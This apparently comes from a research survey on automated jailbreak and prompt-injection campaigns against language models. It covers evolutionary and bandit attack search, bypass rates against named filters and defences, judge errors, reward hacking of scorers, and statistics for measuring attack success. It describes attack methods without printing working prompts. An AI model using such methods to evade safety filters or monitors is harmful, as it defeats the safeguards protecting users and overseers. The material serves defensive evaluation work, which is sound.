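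Exploiting also made the bandit more specialised. Zymet and colleagues trained exploiting and exploring bandits on Mistral-7B, then tested them on Llama-3-70B without further learning. The exploiting bandit's bypass rate was 25%, compared with 45% for one trained on Llama itself. The exploring bandit's rate was 18%, compared with 16% for one trained on Llama. The second comparison somewhat favours the transferred bandit, because the 16% includes early attacks from before the network had learned much.

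Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, apply the same idea to named strategies. The program keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often each strategy works, starting at one half and updated after each generation. A strategy that has worked eight times out of ten gets (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%. The program then gives each strategy a weight

w = 0.4·p̂·(1 + c̄) + 0.4·r + 0.2·√(ln N / n)

where c̄ is the average score of the strategy's attacks and r is how well its description matches an analysis of recent failures. N is the number of times the program has used any strategy, and n the number of times it has used this one. Strategies with a higher weight are more likely to shape the next attacks. The last term, like the bonus in Yu and colleagues' UCB rule, favours strategies that the program has seldom tried.

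Because r doesn't depend on past success, a strategy with no record can still get a high weight if it seems to suit the target's latest refusals. If the analysis recommends a strategy that isn't in the library, a language model writes it. These additions have expanded the library from 37 strategies to 58. Alotaibi and Ahmed also monitor how similar the attacks in a population are. When they become too similar, the program mutates more heavily and produces more children.

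### Varying the procedure

The systems above vary the text of an attack, whereas *RedDarwin*'s coding agent varies whole attack procedures. It started with 47 published jailbreak methods and produced 65 new ones by revising a method, combining two, or inventing one. Revision improved 44 of the 47. Their mean bypass rate across 50 goals and four target models rose from 18.8% to 47.3%.

One of them, a method that disguises words, rose from 0.5% to 60.5% after the agent kept the basic disguise but changed how the method applied and presented it. A program that selected only by current score would have discarded it at the start. When *RedDarwin*'s agent combines two methods, it likewise favours parents whose earlier children did well, regardless of the parents' own scores, because a mediocre method may contain one part that works very well with others.

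Keeping several procedures also helps when the target changes. One new method had a bypass rate of 96.5% on the models used for breeding but 12% on Gemini-3.8-Flash, which the agent had never attacked. Another's rate was 78% during breeding and 84% on Gemini, the highest of any method tested on that model. A tester who went by breeding scores alone would have preferred the first method.

In *Claudini* (2026), which covers white-box attacks, coding agents such as Claude Code read the results of existing algorithms from the GCG family, write a new variant, run it on a fixed amount of computing power, and use the score to plan the next one. Two independent runs against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a filter model from OpenAI, produced very different algorithms. One got 75% of 40 new harmful requests past the filter and the other 80%, compared with 48% for the best published method.

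In another experiment, agents built on two different models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same main idea, so separate islands allow variety but don't guarantee it.

The variety of the starting material made a large difference. *Claudini* measures progress by the loss, which falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the output the attacker wants. Starting with a library of 33 earlier methods, the Opus agent reduced the loss to 0.12. Starting with only GCG and internet access, it reached 2.12. Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning existing methods. The few new ideas were mainly ways to continue when progress stalled, such as changing parts of an attack at random.

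### How to measure variety

The simplest diversity measures compare wording. Self-BLEU, for example, is high when the attacks in a set share many words or phrases. Dang and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get a diversity score and report about 0.84 for RainbowPlus. Their version compares single words, so a mutator can raise the score by swapping in synonyms without changing the trick.

Embedding distance is harder to inflate in this way. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between texts with lists a and b is usually

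1 − (a·b) / (|a||b|)

and testers average it over all pairs of attacks. Swapping synonyms changes this less, but changing the subject can change it a great deal. The same role play, applied once to forgery and once to hacking, may look like two quite different attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn of a related blind spot: every attack in a population may have the same length and layout, with the forbidden request in the middle, while the average distance stays high. When a search stalls and restarts, their program therefore takes a quarter of its new seeds from templates that differ in structure.

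Testers who use a grid can count the occupied cells, but the count can be misleading. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed a filter that discards children too similar to their parents, the share of successful attacks in the grid rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the program was reusing effective prompts in many cells with little change. The categories overlap, and the program files each attack under its intended cell without checking that it belongs there, so a slightly reworded attack can count as a new kind of attack.

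Counting distinct techniques comes closest to measuring what a tester wants to know, but someone has to decide when two techniques differ. The 1,414 tactics in the exploring bandit's column are different texts, but Zymet and colleagues identified nine families when they grouped them by embedding. The same problem affects attack algorithms. One design in *Claudini* has 46 variants that differ only in their settings, and a simple count would treat each as a separate discovery.

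Another way to check for variety is to repair the defence against some attacks and see whether the others still work. If the others are only rewordings, a good repair should stop most of them too. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B on attacks from 12 runs of Rainbow Teaming, and the success rate of attacks from three other runs fell from 92% to 0.3%. This suggests that separate runs had found much the same weaknesses. But PAIR's attacks also stopped working, so the training may simply have made the model more cautious.

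### Does the choice of algorithm matter?

Nasr and colleagues doubt that it matters much how a campaign learns from earlier attacks. Zymet and colleagues found that the exploiting bandit produced five times as many bypasses as random choice from the same material. Since random choice learns nothing, this result shows that learning helps, which Nasr and colleagues would accept, but it leaves open whether one way of learning is much better than another.

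Alotaibi and Ahmed tested one component more directly. They replaced their strategy weights with random choice and left the rest of the program unchanged. The number of goals with a bypass within 100 iterations fell from 50 out of 50 to 44 on GPT-4o-mini, and from 49 to 45 on Llama-3.3-70B. They ran each version only once, and neither difference was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

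In more than half of the 211 searches in their query logs, the first batch of attacks, usually 24, already contained a bypass, so the program didn't need to breed new ones. Many of these batches included attacks that had worked on earlier goals. A better rule for choosing strategies can help only with the remaining goals, which may be why the effect isn't larger.

Comparisons between whole systems show larger gaps, but the systems differ in more than their algorithms. Zymet and colleagues report that their bandit bypassed Llama-3-70B's defences on 93% of 400 goals from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, with up to 150 tries per goal. For AutoDAN-Turbo, they quote 67% from its own paper. However, their bandit had thousands of ready-made tactics and 10,000 practice attacks on the same model, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo has to discover its strategies. Dang and colleagues report that RainbowPlus's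 average bypass rate on HarmBench across twelve models was only 3.9 percentage points higher than AutoDAN-Turbo's.

When a new algorithm beats an untuned rival, much of its lead may come from tuning. In *Claudini*, an automatic search over the settings of the strongest published method cut its loss from 3.78 to 1.70 without changing the algorithm. The agents' best design reached 0.12, so better algorithms also helped, at least with white-box access. Zymet and colleagues' exploring and exploiting bandits are the same algorithm with one setting changed, and that change raised the number of bypasses from 1,552 to 4,500.

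## How bypass rates are counted across rounds

Papers on attacking language models usually report an "attack success rate" (ASR). In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that most of these figures are shares of goals, not of attacks as the name suggests, and that papers differ in how many tries they allow each goal. In a campaign of many rounds, testers can also either count each round separately or add the rounds up.

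The table lists the main measures. Round t has nₜ attacks, of which bₜ are bypasses, and the campaign has G goals. A goal is broken once an attack on it succeeds.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Per-round rate | bₜ / nₜ | How often do this round's attacks get through? |
| Pooled rate | (b₁ + … + bₜ) / (n₁ + … + nₜ) | What share of all attacks so far got through? |
| Coverage, Cₜ | goals broken by round t / G | How many of the forbidden results can the attacker get? |
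| Success within k attempts | goals broken in their first k attacks / G | How much can the attacker get on a fixed budget per goal? |
| Round of first bypass | the first round with a bypass for a given goal | How long does the defence hold? |
| Highest severity so far | the largest score of any attack up to round t | How bad is the worst result so far? |
| Coverage slope | slope of a straight line fitted to C₁, C₂, … | How fast do new goals fall, on average? |

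### One campaign, three bypass rates

Take an invented campaign with 20 goals and 100 attacks a round.

| Round | Bypasses (per-round rate) | Pooled rate so far | Goals broken so far | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (5%) | 5.0% | 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 20 (20%) | 12.5% | 7 | 35% |
| 3 | 45 (45%) | 23.3% | 8 | 40% |
| 4 | 60 (60%) | 32.5% | 8 | 40% |
| 5 | 62 (62%) | 38.4% | 8 | 40% |

The tester could truthfully report a bypass rate of 62%, 38.4% or 40%. The last round's rate, 62%, measures the attacker after it has learned from all the earlier rounds. The pooled rate, 38.4% (192 bypasses in 500 attacks), includes the early rounds, when the attacker was still searching. It is useful for estimating how many queries each bypass takes (about 2.6), but it depends on when the tester stops, and after two rounds it was 12.5%.

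Coverage has stayed at 40% since round 3. The attacker has since become more reliable at the same eight goals but has achieved no new ones, which a developer could not tell from the rise from 45% to 62% alone.

The table also shows that the program favoured the eight broken goals. With an even split, each goal would get five attacks a round, so those eight could yield at most 40 bypasses. They yielded 62, so at least 62 of the 100 attacks targeted them, which leaves at most 38 for the other 12 goals, or about three each. Coverage may have stalled because those 12 goals are hard, or because the program had almost stopped trying them. Readers can't tell which unless the tester reports the number of attacks per goal.

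In real data, coverage can be hundreds of times higher than the per-attack rate. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues held, participants broke every challenge, but on one challenge, where Prompt Sandwiching defended GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded.

The denominator of a bypass rate is sometimes unclear. Deep and colleagues define their leak rate as the percentage of rounds with a leak, yet they report 0.4% for one defence over 25 rounds, when a single leaky round would give 4%. The reported figure matches one leak in 250 attacks, so it appears to be a rate per attack.

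### Success within k attempts

Coverage depends on how many attacks each goal receives, so many papers fix a budget of k attempts per goal and count the goals broken within it. Comparisons can mislead when the budgets differ. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which Generation Exploitation broke 89% of goals and GCG, the white-box attack, broke 31%. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies per goal under various settings and kept the most promising one, while GCG got one reply per goal. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

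Changing how many replies each attack may draw can reverse which attack ranks higher. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran two attacks on 50 goals against Vicuna-7B, a small open model. DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, succeeded on 32% of goals with one reply per goal, and an attack that keeps rewording the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When each could draw at most five replies, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewording attack on 16%. The five-reply limit also cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

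Repeating a request can raise the bypass rate a lot without any attack technique. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 forbidden requests, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B. The model answered none of them when it gave one reply to each, but with 100 replies to each it answered half of them at least once, according to the strictest of their three judges. Chouldechova and colleagues tried 160 requests on the same model, 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up, and got answers to 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% against that model with about as many tries, although with a different judge.

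These results are the baseline for any claim about breeding. A campaign that breaks 83% of goals with 50 queries each might have done as well without its mutator or its choice of parents. To find out, the tester has to send unchanged requests, or new attacks with no parents, 50 times per goal.

### Why 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ misleads

This formula gives the chance of at least one success in k independent tries that each succeed with probability p. Using a bypass rate per attack as p can overstate the coverage for a given budget. In the invented campaign, each goal received 25 attacks on average, and 40% of goals had at least one successful attack. With the pooled rate of 38.4% as p, the formula predicts a success for almost every goal. Even with the 5% rate from round 1, before any breeding, it predicts 72%.

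Part of the gap arises because some goals are harder than others. Suppose two defences are tested on 20 goals and each lets through 10% of attacks on average. The first lets through 10% on every goal, while the second lets through half on four goals and none on the other 16. After 25 independent tries per goal, the attacker would break about 93% of goals against the first defence and 20% against the second. The formula gives 93% for both. The average rate overstates coverage whenever goals differ in difficulty, because extra tries on an easy goal are wasted once the attacker has broken it.

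Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in an experiment with 100 harmful requests and two Llama 2 models. As they raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, the average success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the success rate within 49 tries rose. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above, and 49 tries were enough to make success likely for those requests.

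Differences in difficulty also change the shape of the curve. For a single goal, the chance that it is still unbroken shrinks by the same factor with every try. For a mixed set of goals, progress slows down as the easy ones fall. If the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of goals unbroken after k tries is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1 / (k + 1)

so 10% remain after nine tries and 1% after 99. The formula with the average rate of 50% would leave only 0.2% after nine. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives the general rule, for benchmark problems instead of attacks. The unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ, a power law, if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹.

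The success rate at large budgets therefore depends on how many goals are nearly impossible, and a short campaign gives almost no information about them. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) examines best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends many randomly altered copies of one request. Earlier work had reported that success followed a power law for this attack, and some researchers had assumed a particular distribution of difficulty and extrapolated from 100 tries to 1,000. *Escaping Alignment* finds that success does not follow a clean power law, and uses a different distribution in which far fewer goals have a near-zero chance of success per try. Two models that assume different distributions can fit the first 100 tries equally well but give different predictions for the next 900.

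The formula also assumes that tries are independent, which breeding undermines. Suppose ten attacks each have a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 65%. If they are all bred from one parent and rely on the same trick, which either works on this goal or doesn't, the chance stays at 10% and the formula's estimate is too high. Breeding can also make the estimate too low. An attacker whose success rate rises from 1% to 40% by the tenth round will break far more goals than the formula predicts from the initial 1%.

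Nguyen and colleagues recommend measuring success at several budgets and plotting the curve. For a campaign, this means recording every attack in order, with its goal and result, so that anyone can later calculate coverage for a smaller budget.

### Time to the first bypass

Two defences with the same final coverage can differ in how soon they were bypassed. In the invented campaign, four goals were first bypassed in round 1, three in round 2 and one in round 3, so the median round of first bypass for these eight goals is 1.5. Reported alone, this median suggests that the defence fails almost immediately, although 12 of the 20 goals were not bypassed in any of the five rounds.

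Statisticians call the 12 surviving goals censored, because the tester knows only that their first bypass would come after round 5, if it came at all. Leaving them out biases the median downwards, because the goals that take longest are the most likely to be missing. The median for all 20 goals is beyond round 5, so it should be reported as "more than five rounds".

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues report the median number of queries before their search program found its first bypass. They note that this median excludes scenarios the program failed to break within 800 queries. For GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, a defence that marks trusted text, the median is 73.5, but the program broke only 47% of the scenarios, so the median for all of them is above 800. For the same model with MELON, the median is 110 and the program broke 71%. The reported medians therefore make MELON look like the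 stronger defence, although the program broke it in many more scenarios.

A survival curve uses the censored goals correctly. It shows the share of goals still unbroken after each round, and the standard way to calculate it, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/m₁) × (1 − d₂/m₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/mₜ)

where mⱼ is the number of unbroken goals that the tester attacks in round j and dⱼ is the number that fall in that round. For the invented campaign, S(3) = (1 − 4/20)(1 − 3/16)(1 − 1/13) = 0.60, and it stays there. The median is the round in which the curve drops to 0.5, which it never does.

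When every goal stays in the campaign to the end, S(t) is one minus coverage. The formula becomes useful when some goals drop out. If the tester had given up on three of the 13 unbroken goals after round 2 to save money, only ten would have been under attack in round 3, and S(3) would be 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.585. Plain coverage would still be 40%, because the three abandoned goals would be counted as if they had survived further attacks. The estimate assumes that goals drop out for reasons unrelated to how soon they would be broken. A tester who abandons the goals that look hopeless breaks this assumption and makes the defence look weaker than it is.

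Each ratio dⱼ/mⱼ is also useful by itself, because it gives the share of surviving goals that the attacker achieved in round j. In the invented campaign these shares are 20%, 19%, 8%, 0% and 0%. A rising share would be good evidence that the attacker is improving, but a falling share is ambiguous because the attacker achieves the easy goals first and faces a harder set each round.

### Slopes and maxima

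*Proteus* (Zhou, 2026) reduces the coverage curve to one number, the slope of a fitted line. The program it describes, also called Proteus, rewrites malicious "skills", add-on packages of instructions and code for AI agents, until they pass a security check and do real harm when an agent runs them. It starts from 20 seeds and gives each one up to five rounds. Zhou calculates the share of seeds with at least one success by each round, fits a straight line to these shares by least squares, and calls its slope the learning curve slope. Each seed counts only once, so the slope measures coverage, with seeds in place of goals, rather than all bypasses so far, as the name could suggest.

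For five rounds, the least-squares slope is

(−2C₁ − C₂ + C₄ + 2C₅) / 10

The slope can't exceed 0.30, which it reaches only if no attack succeeds in the first two rounds and every attack succeeds from the fourth round on. In the invented campaign it is 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points a round. A line fitted to the running total of bypasses (5, 25, 70, 130, 192) would rise by about 48 a round, and the total would keep growing for as long as the attacker repeated old successes.

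The slope does not measure the level of the curve. It is zero both for a defence that is bypassed on every goal in round 1 and for one that is never bypassed. An attacker can also exceed a slope of 0.10, which Zhou takes as a sign of strong learning across rounds, without learning anything. If each unbroken seed has a 30% chance of being broken in each round, coverage rises on average from 30% to 51%, 66%, 76% and 83% over five rounds, and the slope is 0.13. A high slope is therefore evidence of learning only when a similar attacker without feedback has a lower one.

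Zhou does run such comparisons, but the number of seeds behind them is uncertain. Two of the simpler attackers have success rates of 28.6% and 42.9%, or two sevenths and three sevenths. With 20 seeds, every rate would be a multiple of 5%, so these runs probably used a different number.

The highest severity score so far is a useful measure when one failure defeats the defence, as when it guards a password. Deep and colleagues plot this measure for every round and call a leak critical when its score reaches 0.90. Under their scoring rules, a reply containing all three secrets scores 0.90, but so does one containing two secrets plus the chatbot's name and four copied phrases.

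A running maximum never falls, and it tends to rise with more attacks even when neither the attacker nor the defence changes. Suppose each attack has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a critical leak. A campaign of 250 attacks then has a 22% chance of at least one such leak, and a campaign of 5,000 has a more than 99% chance. The maxima of two defences can therefore be compared only if both received the same number of queries. A single reply wrongly given the top score can also keep the curve there for the rest of the campaign, so testers should read the reply behind each new maximum.

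### What counts as one observation

The margin of error depends on what the tester counts as a separate observation. If the 500 attacks in the invented campaign were independent, the pooled rate of 38.4% would have a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The coverage figure of 40% is based on only 20 goals. If those goals are a random sample of the forbidden results that matter, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%.

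The attacks are not independent either, because many share a parent. Survey statisticians handle groups of similar respondents by dividing the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the size of each group and ρ the correlation within it. If the 100 attacks in round 5 come from ten families of ten, and ρ is 0.5, they carry as much information as about 18 independent attacks. The margin around 62% grows from 10 to about 22 percentage points. The rise from 60% to 62% between the last two rounds would be well within the noise even if every attack were independent.

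This choice matters most when a campaign finds nothing. If n independent trials produce no bypass, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is the p at which such a result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this bound is close to 3/n. If 15,000 independent attacks, the total that Deep and colleagues reached, produce no bypasses, the upper bound is about 0.02% per attack. But if the attacks came from three campaigns, and the later attacks in each descended from earlier ones, the relevant measure may be the probability that a new campaign finds at least one bypass. With three campaigns and no bypasses, the upper bound on that probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. It would take 59 campaigns without a bypass to bring it below 5%.

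The bound of 63% is pessimistic, because a campaign that tries thousands of varied attacks is stronger evidence than one that tries ten. But the bound of 0.02% is much too optimistic if an early choice, such as the first strategy to produce a partial leak, shapes all the later attacks. Several short campaigns with different seeds would show how much results vary between runs, which one long campaign can't do. Nasr and colleagues, who ran their search once per scenario, report high variance between runs and expect that repeated runs would have broken more scenarios.

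Testers must also decide whether to count a group of people as one attacker. Nasr and colleagues' search program broke 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and contest participants had attempted. The participants together broke all 29, but this counts a scenario as broken if any of them succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one. The best single participant who attempted all 29 broke 75%.

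### When the judge is wrong

Every measure so far takes the judge's word for what is a bypass. If α is the true bypass rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real bypasses that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it wrongly passes, then the reported rate is, on average,

TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Suppose that 1% of 1,000 attacks succeed, and that the judge labels every success correctly but also labels 2% of failures as successes. It will report 10 real bypasses and about 20 false ones, so the reported rate will be 3%, three times the true rate. Two thirds of the attacks that the controller selects as parents will be failures, and most of the next round's attacks will be variants of attacks that never worked.

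The same judge's errors would matter little later in a successful campaign. If half of the 1,000 attacks succeeded, it would add ten false bypasses to 500 real ones, and only about 2% of the parents would be false. Judge error therefore matters most in the first rounds and against strong defences, when real bypasses are rare. A second judge can help then. If it also counts 2% of failed attacks as bypasses, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, both judges will accept fewer than one false bypass per 1,000 attacks on average. However, two language models may well make the same mistakes.

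Small judging errors also add up when each goal is attacked many times. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that mistakes 1% of failed attacks for successes would mark about 39.5% of goals as broken after 50 tries each, even if no attack worked. In the invented campaign, with 25 attacks per goal, a 2% error rate would produce 40% coverage without any successful attacks. The bypass count would reveal the problem, since these errors account for only ten of the 192 bypasses.

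In principle, a tester who knows the judge's error rates can recover the true rate by subtracting FPR from the reported rate and dividing the result by TPR − FPR. For the judge above, (3% − 2%) / (1 − 0.02) gives about 1%, which matches the true rate. But if the tester had measured the false positive rate as 3% instead of 2%, the same calculation would give zero.

A judge's error rates can also differ between targets. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that attackers actually bypass half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge misses more successful attacks on the first system and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second, so the measured bypass rates are 46% and 60%. The same can happen between rounds of one campaign. The replies change as the attacks change, so a judge that was accurate in round 1 may not be accurate in round 50.

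Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme case of judges disagreeing about the same attack, which translates a request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases put the attack's success rate at 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks. A language model that checked whether the reply was useful put it at 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that in 31 the target had only translated the request back into English. The language model was not always the strictest judge, however. A trained classifier recorded no successes for another attack, DeepInception, while the language model put its success rate at 37.3%.

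A judge can also miss the same attacks as the defence. Deep and colleagues' output rule and scorer both check for exact strings, so an encoded secret would pass the rule and still score zero. They acknowledge this and suggest adding a second scorer that recognises paraphrased and encoded leaks.

### Grading the reply: StrongREJECT

StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a grade for how useful the reply would be to someone with the forbidden aim. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

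(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

which runs from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. A reply with s = 4 and c = 3 scores 5/8, or 0.625. A reply that avoids refusing but is as vague and unconvincing as possible scores 0, which removes most of the "empty" jailbreaks that a search for refusal phrases would count.

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the average score as its main measure, because a yes-or-no rate counts a half-useful reply the same as a fully useful one. Nguyen and colleagues convert the score to a yes-or-no verdict, counting anything above 0.5 as a bypass. The two methods can give different results. Ten replies that each score 0.5 have the same average as five that score 1 and five that score 0, but Nguyen and colleagues would count no bypasses in the first set and five in the second.

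The instructions tell the judging model to choose the higher rating when in doubt, which makes false bypasses more likely. The score also doesn't measure whether a reply is correct, so a reply with detailed, confident instructions that would never work can score 1.

When choosing which attacks to breed from, the controller can use the StrongREJECT grade to rank attacks that get partly useful replies, but not attacks that are refused, because every refusal scores 0. Against a defence that refuses nearly everything, the grade is therefore no more useful in the first rounds than a yes-or-no judge.

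### Reward hacking

Even if the errors above start as accidents, selection makes them systematic. If some feature of a reply leads the judge to count a failed attack as a bypass, attacks that produce this feature score well and become parents, so later attacks tend to produce it too. This process, known as reward hacking, raises both the judge's false positive rate and the reported bypass rate from round to round.

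Nasr and colleagues' attack on StruQ shows how this happens. A real attack on StruQ gets the model to abandon its task and print a phrase that the attacker wants. The score was based on the probability the target model assigned to that phrase. Their trained attacker could write both the phrase and the text around it, and it learned to repeat the same string many times, which makes a language model more likely to produce that string again. The score rose only because of this general tendency, which language models have with or without StruQ, but a curve of the average score would have looked like steady progress against the defence.

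Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure none exploited a flaw in the scoring. They advise testers to keep the score close to the real aim and to read the attacks as they change, because a single number can rise for the wrong reason.

An attacker can also drift away from the goal. If it rewords a request for a weapon into a request for a history of weapons, the target will answer helpfully, and a judge given only the reworded request may count this as a bypass. To prevent this, Markasserithodi and colleagues multiply a score for getting past the defence by a score for how well the reply serves the original request. A harmless rewording could score 1 and 0, which multiply to 0, while an attack that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25; adding the scores would give both attempts 1. On 100 examples, the second score had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings.

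Another precaution is to use one judge to guide the search and a different one to score the final result. Nguyen and colleagues could not fully separate the two, because the language model they used as their strict judge also wrote the prompts for one of the attacks, which rephrases requests persuasively. That attack's success rate against Vicuna-7B was 100% according to this judge and 18% according to the trained classifier. They do not know how much of the gap comes from the model's double role.

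### False alarms on harmless requests

A defence that refuses every request has a bypass rate of zero. Any bypass rate therefore needs a second figure beside it, the false-alarm rate:

harmless requests that the defence blocks / all harmless requests tested

Many defences let the developer trade a lower bypass rate for a higher false-alarm rate, or the reverse. A filter scores each input and blocks everything above a threshold, so a lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless requests. If the bypass rate falls after the developer repairs such a filter between rounds, the filter may have become better at telling attacks from ordinary requests, or only stricter. The developer can tell which by measuring each version's false-alarm rate on the same harmless requests. Better still, the developer can set each version's threshold so that it blocks the same share of those requests,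 say 1%, and then compare bypass rates.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high. If a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are attacks, a filter with that rate will block about 10,000 harmless requests, or 100 for every attack.

The measured refusal rate on harmless requests depends heavily on which requests the tester picks. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a model to refuse reworded harmful requests, many of them framed as fiction, and it refused none of 100 ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. (With 100 trials, the 95% upper bound is still about 3%.) On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the model refused more often than before training, mainly when the request involved fiction or role play. The training had taught it to refuse because of the framing as well as the harm. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of helpfulness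 marked out of ten, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50, which the Alpaca test alone would not have shown.

For AI agents, testers often measure how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes, which also captures harm that a defence does without blocking a request outright. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard, a filter against prompt injection, cut the share of scenarios that the search program broke from 100% to 71%, one of the better results among the defences they tested on that model. But it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that filters like this would keep their advantage if developers tuned them to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

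## Bypass rates against a defence that stays the same

When a defence stays fixed, the bypass rate can change only because of the attacker or chance. Researchers have recorded rates that rise within a few rounds and level off, and others that stay near zero for hundreds of rounds and then jump.

### An early rise, then a plateau

Nasr and colleagues' search program was allowed 800 queries per scenario, but most runs used fewer. Progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, or 13 to 25 rounds of eight attacks.

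The 80 scenarios came from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI assistants that use tools such as email and calendars. Each pairs a user's request with something an attacker wants the assistant to do. The table compares AgentDojo's ready-made attack template, which is the same for every defence, with the search program. The search figures are coverage, measured over scenarios instead of goals. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are filters.

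| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median queries to first bypass (Gemini) | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
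| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

The bypass rate on Gemini rose very early. The median bypass took 13 queries, which falls in the second round, when the mutator has results from only one batch. Many of these bypasses therefore came more from good first guesses than from breeding, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's query logs.

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A developer who tested only with the template would have measured 0% both before and after adding Spotlighting, and could not have told whether Spotlighting had any effect. The search program succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. With 80 scenarios, each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the drop. But the program ran only once per scenario, so variation between runs could have contributed.

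Part of the gap between the template and the search program exists because the template is a single attack, while the search program could send 800.

The other defences in the study did no better. Against Meta-SecAlign, AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported bypass rate of 2%, while the search program reached 96%. The trained attacker succeeded on every test against StruQ. On HarmBench, it reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model on examples of attacks, and 98% against RPO, which adds a protective text to the prompt. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because they used different benchmarks and chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence.

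The level at which the bypass rate plateaus also depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. With Llama-3.3-70B as the target, the search program broke 76% of scenarios against MELON without any information about how MELON works. When the mutator had a full description, it quickly found attacks that take effect only in the run with the user's real request, and the share of scenarios broken rose to 95%.

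### A long quiet stretch, then a jump

Deep and colleagues ran each defence until it had a critical leak (a score of at least 0.90) or 500 rounds had passed. With no defence, the attacker extracted everything by round 9. Five defences lasted longer but eventually had a critical leak.

| Defence | Round of first critical leak | Attacks sent by then |
|---|---|---|
| Screening inputs with fixed patterns and a language model | 39 | 390 |
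| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 | 490 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | 84 | 840 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user's input | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the system prompt | 277 | 2,770 |

Deep and colleagues describe the same two phases in all five campaigns. For a long time most attacks scored zero and a few drew out fragments of the instructions. Then the highest score jumped from near zero to 0.90 or more in a single round.

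The scoring makes such jumps likely. All three secrets are in the same system prompt, so an attack that gets the chatbot to copy the prompt reveals all of them at once. An attack has few ways to score between 0.10, for a couple of copied phrases, and 0.90, for the three secrets.

An attacker who learns nothing could also produce this curve, since it shows a running maximum. If every attack has the same small chance of causing a critical leak, the wait for the first one varies enormously. For two equally strong defences, the chance that one lasts at least r times as long as the other is

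2 / (1 + r)

The longest and shortest times in the table differ by a factor of 7.1. For two equally strong defences, the chance of a difference at least this large is about 25%. For five, the chance that the longest and shortest times differ by this much is about 75%. Deep and colleagues appear to have run each extended campaign only once, so the order of the defences in the table could be luck.

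The small leaks are better evidence that the attacker learned. With security rules at both ends of the prompt, 0.4% of attacks leaked something in the 25-round test, compared with 3.8% over the 277 rounds. At a constant rate of 3.8%, the 250 attacks in the short test should have produced nine or ten leaks instead of one. This comparison is less certain because related attacks tend to succeed together, but the attacker probably got better at extracting fragments.

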